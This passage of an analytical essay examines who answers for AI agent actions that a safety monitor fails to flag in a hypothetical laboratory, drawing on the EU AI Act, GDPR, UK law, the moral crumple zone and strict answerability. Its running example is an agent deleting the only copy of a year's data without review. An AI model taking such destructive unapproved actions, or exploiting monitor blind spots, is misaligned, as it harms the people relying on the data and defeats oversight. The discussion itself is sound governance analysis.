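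The UK's rewritten version of the rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Guidance on AI from the UK's data protection regulator, which predates the Act, indicates what "meaningful" requires. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to depart from it, and they should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. A reviewer who reads only the monitor's summary would probably fail this test, though one who spends two minutes on the original application might pass.

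The UK Act is more lenient towards solely automated decisions. An organisation may generally take them, except where sensitive data such as health records are involved, provided that it informs people and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards could also help the laboratory, because a complaint from a rejected applicant brings to a person's attention an action that the monitor did not flag.

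The next table applies each rule to the laboratory. Every entry is an inference.

| Rule | A flagged action that a person reviews | An unflagged action |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Counts towards oversight if the reviewer can override the agent | Acceptable if people can effectively oversee the agents as a whole |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, with SCHUFA | Not solely automated, unless the reviewer relies too heavily on a score | Solely automated, so the laboratory needs an exception |
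| UK test | Depends on whether the review is meaningful | Solely automated, so the laboratory must offer the safeguards |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why the two European rules can give different answers. Under the wording of Article 22, the test is whether a person takes part in the decision, and a reviewer who approves everything by habit may pass it. Under Article 14, the test is whether somebody can effectively watch the process and step in. They conclude that a prepared overseer who can step in may protect people better than a person who must approve every case. The revised version of the laboratory could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still need an exception under Article 22 for each rejection that no person reads.

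### One missed deletion

Most of the laboratory's possible harms fall outside these laws, but somebody still has to answer for them. For example, the agent might delete old data after a colleague's backup has failed. The monitor gives the deletion a low score, nobody reviews it, and the only copy of a year's measurements is lost.

Nobody involved knew about that deletion as it happened, so nobody could have stopped it then. They had different opportunities to prevent it beforehand.

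| Person | What they could have done earlier | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Report doubts about what the monitor misses | Keeping quiet about a gap they had noticed |
| Manager | Keep copies of deleted files, or hold such deletions for approval | Never having anyone check what the monitor misses |
| Monitor's developer | Test the monitor on deletions and publish its weak points | Hiding a poor result |
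| Agent's developer | Train the agent to ask before it deletes original data | Ignoring a known tendency to delete too much |

Each of the four can blame one of the others. The manager relied on the monitor's test results, the monitor's developer did not know about the backup, and the agent's developer expected customers to restrict what the agent could delete. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that agents widen the differences in what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve the problem.

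The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 paper describes who tends to take the blame in such cases. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a light in the control room led the operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, yet public accounts stressed the operators' errors.

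The laboratory's reviewer is in a similar position, because a missing flag means only that the monitor gave the action a low score. After the deletion, an investigator would find the reviewer's name on that day's rota and might well start with them. Article 26 could encourage this because, although its duties fall on the organisation, the organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, whose names are the easiest to find.

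Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. If the monitor had flagged the deletion and the reviewer had approved it in five seconds despite having time to open the record, much of the fault would be the reviewer's. If managers had allowed only twenty seconds per case, more of the fault would be the managers'. But if the monitor did not flag the action, a reviewer who knew of no gap in the monitor had neither the information nor the opportunity to do better.

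### Owing an account without being at fault

Clearing the reviewer can leave nobody responsible, especially if everyone else also behaved reasonably. Baum and colleagues try to close this gap with a theory of strict answerability, which they take from earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some roles come with a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, as a surgeon must guard against injuring patients.
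2. When a person delegates work to an agent, setting the agent's terms, inspecting what it does and revising the terms is how that person fulfils the duty.
3. What people have to answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against.
4. So if that kind of harm occurs, the person who delegated owes an account of it, even if they did everything the duty required.

Being answerable, in this sense, means owing reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. The colleague who lost the data can ask the manager for an explanation even if nobody can reconstruct why the monitor gave the deletion a low score. The manager could offer a justification, showing that the arrangement was right as it stood. Or the manager could offer an excuse, accepting that the arrangement was wrong but explaining why blame would be unfair, for instance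 because nobody could have been expected to know about the backup. The manager could also deny that the agent caused the loss, or argue that guarding against this kind of harm was not their responsibility. If none of these replies is true, the manager can only acknowledge the failure or apologise, and blame may then be fair.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to. If the manager could not have foreseen the deletion, there was no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the manager had no chance to respond to this deletion as it happened, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against lost data in general. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against a harm.

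This reply is convincing for lost data, because anyone who lets agents delete files knows that they might delete the wrong one. It is less convincing for harm that nobody had imagined, since it is hard to take precautions against something one has no idea of. Whether a harm counts as imagined depends largely on how broadly one describes it. A description as broad as "damage from agents" would make the manager answerable for nearly everything.

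Others besides the manager may have to answer for the deletion. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of the person who delegates from failures of the technology. If the manager didn't tell the agents or the monitor that original data needed special care, or didn't have anyone inspect the records, the manager is at fault in the ordinary way. If the manager did all this and the system didn't follow the instructions, the provider has to answer. Both may owe a full account of the same deletion, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. This corrects the idea of the crumple zone, since a manager who shifts attention to the reviewer or the monitor's developer still owes just as much of an explanation.

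Luck still affects the outcome. A second laboratory could have the same agents, monitor and rules, but backups that worked. Its manager would have taken the same risk and have much less to explain. Baum and colleagues accept that their theory changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. Luck now affects whether the rules that someone wrote under uncertainty cover the case that comes up. They also leave aside who should pay for the damage.

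The theory covers only a single supervisor, which is a harder problem here because at the laboratory an engineer chose the monitor, a manager approved the threshold and a director wanted the results. Applying the theory to all three is an inference. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on separate Commission guidelines about transparency, reports that the Commission considers the deployer to be whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. That test suggests that whoever decided to run these agents with this monitor should give the first account.

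A laboratory can also decide who answers for a missed action before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the EU's voluntary code requires developers of general-purpose models to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement is a good protection against crumple zones, because a person with a title but no resources can easily be blamed for failures they had no means to prevent.

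AI developers already have to give accounts of this kind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, whether these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies have to reply whether or not anyone finds them at fault.

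### Whether being answerable shows control

The manager may have to answer for the deletion without having been in control of it. Strict answerability is meant for such cases. Baum and colleagues accept that someone who delegates to an agent handling dozens of items an hour has given up control over individual actions, but they still hold that person answerable. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines on transparency, an organisation can be a deployer without having technical control of the system.

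Answerability does not prove control. If it did, any organisation could obtain control by naming someone to answer for its system. The fixed version of the laboratory could appoint a director to answer for all 100,000 daily actions and change nothing else. A director who did not understand the system would not even satisfy the tracing condition.

Answerability does show that somebody had an earlier chance to take precautions, and it matters when they had it. In the revised version, the manager can report which unflagged deletions staff read last month, what they found and which rule they changed. If the report is true, it is evidence of control while the agents were running, though not of control over the deletion that nobody saw. In the fixed version, the manager may answer just as honestly, but only about the monitor and the threshold that the laboratory chose before launch.
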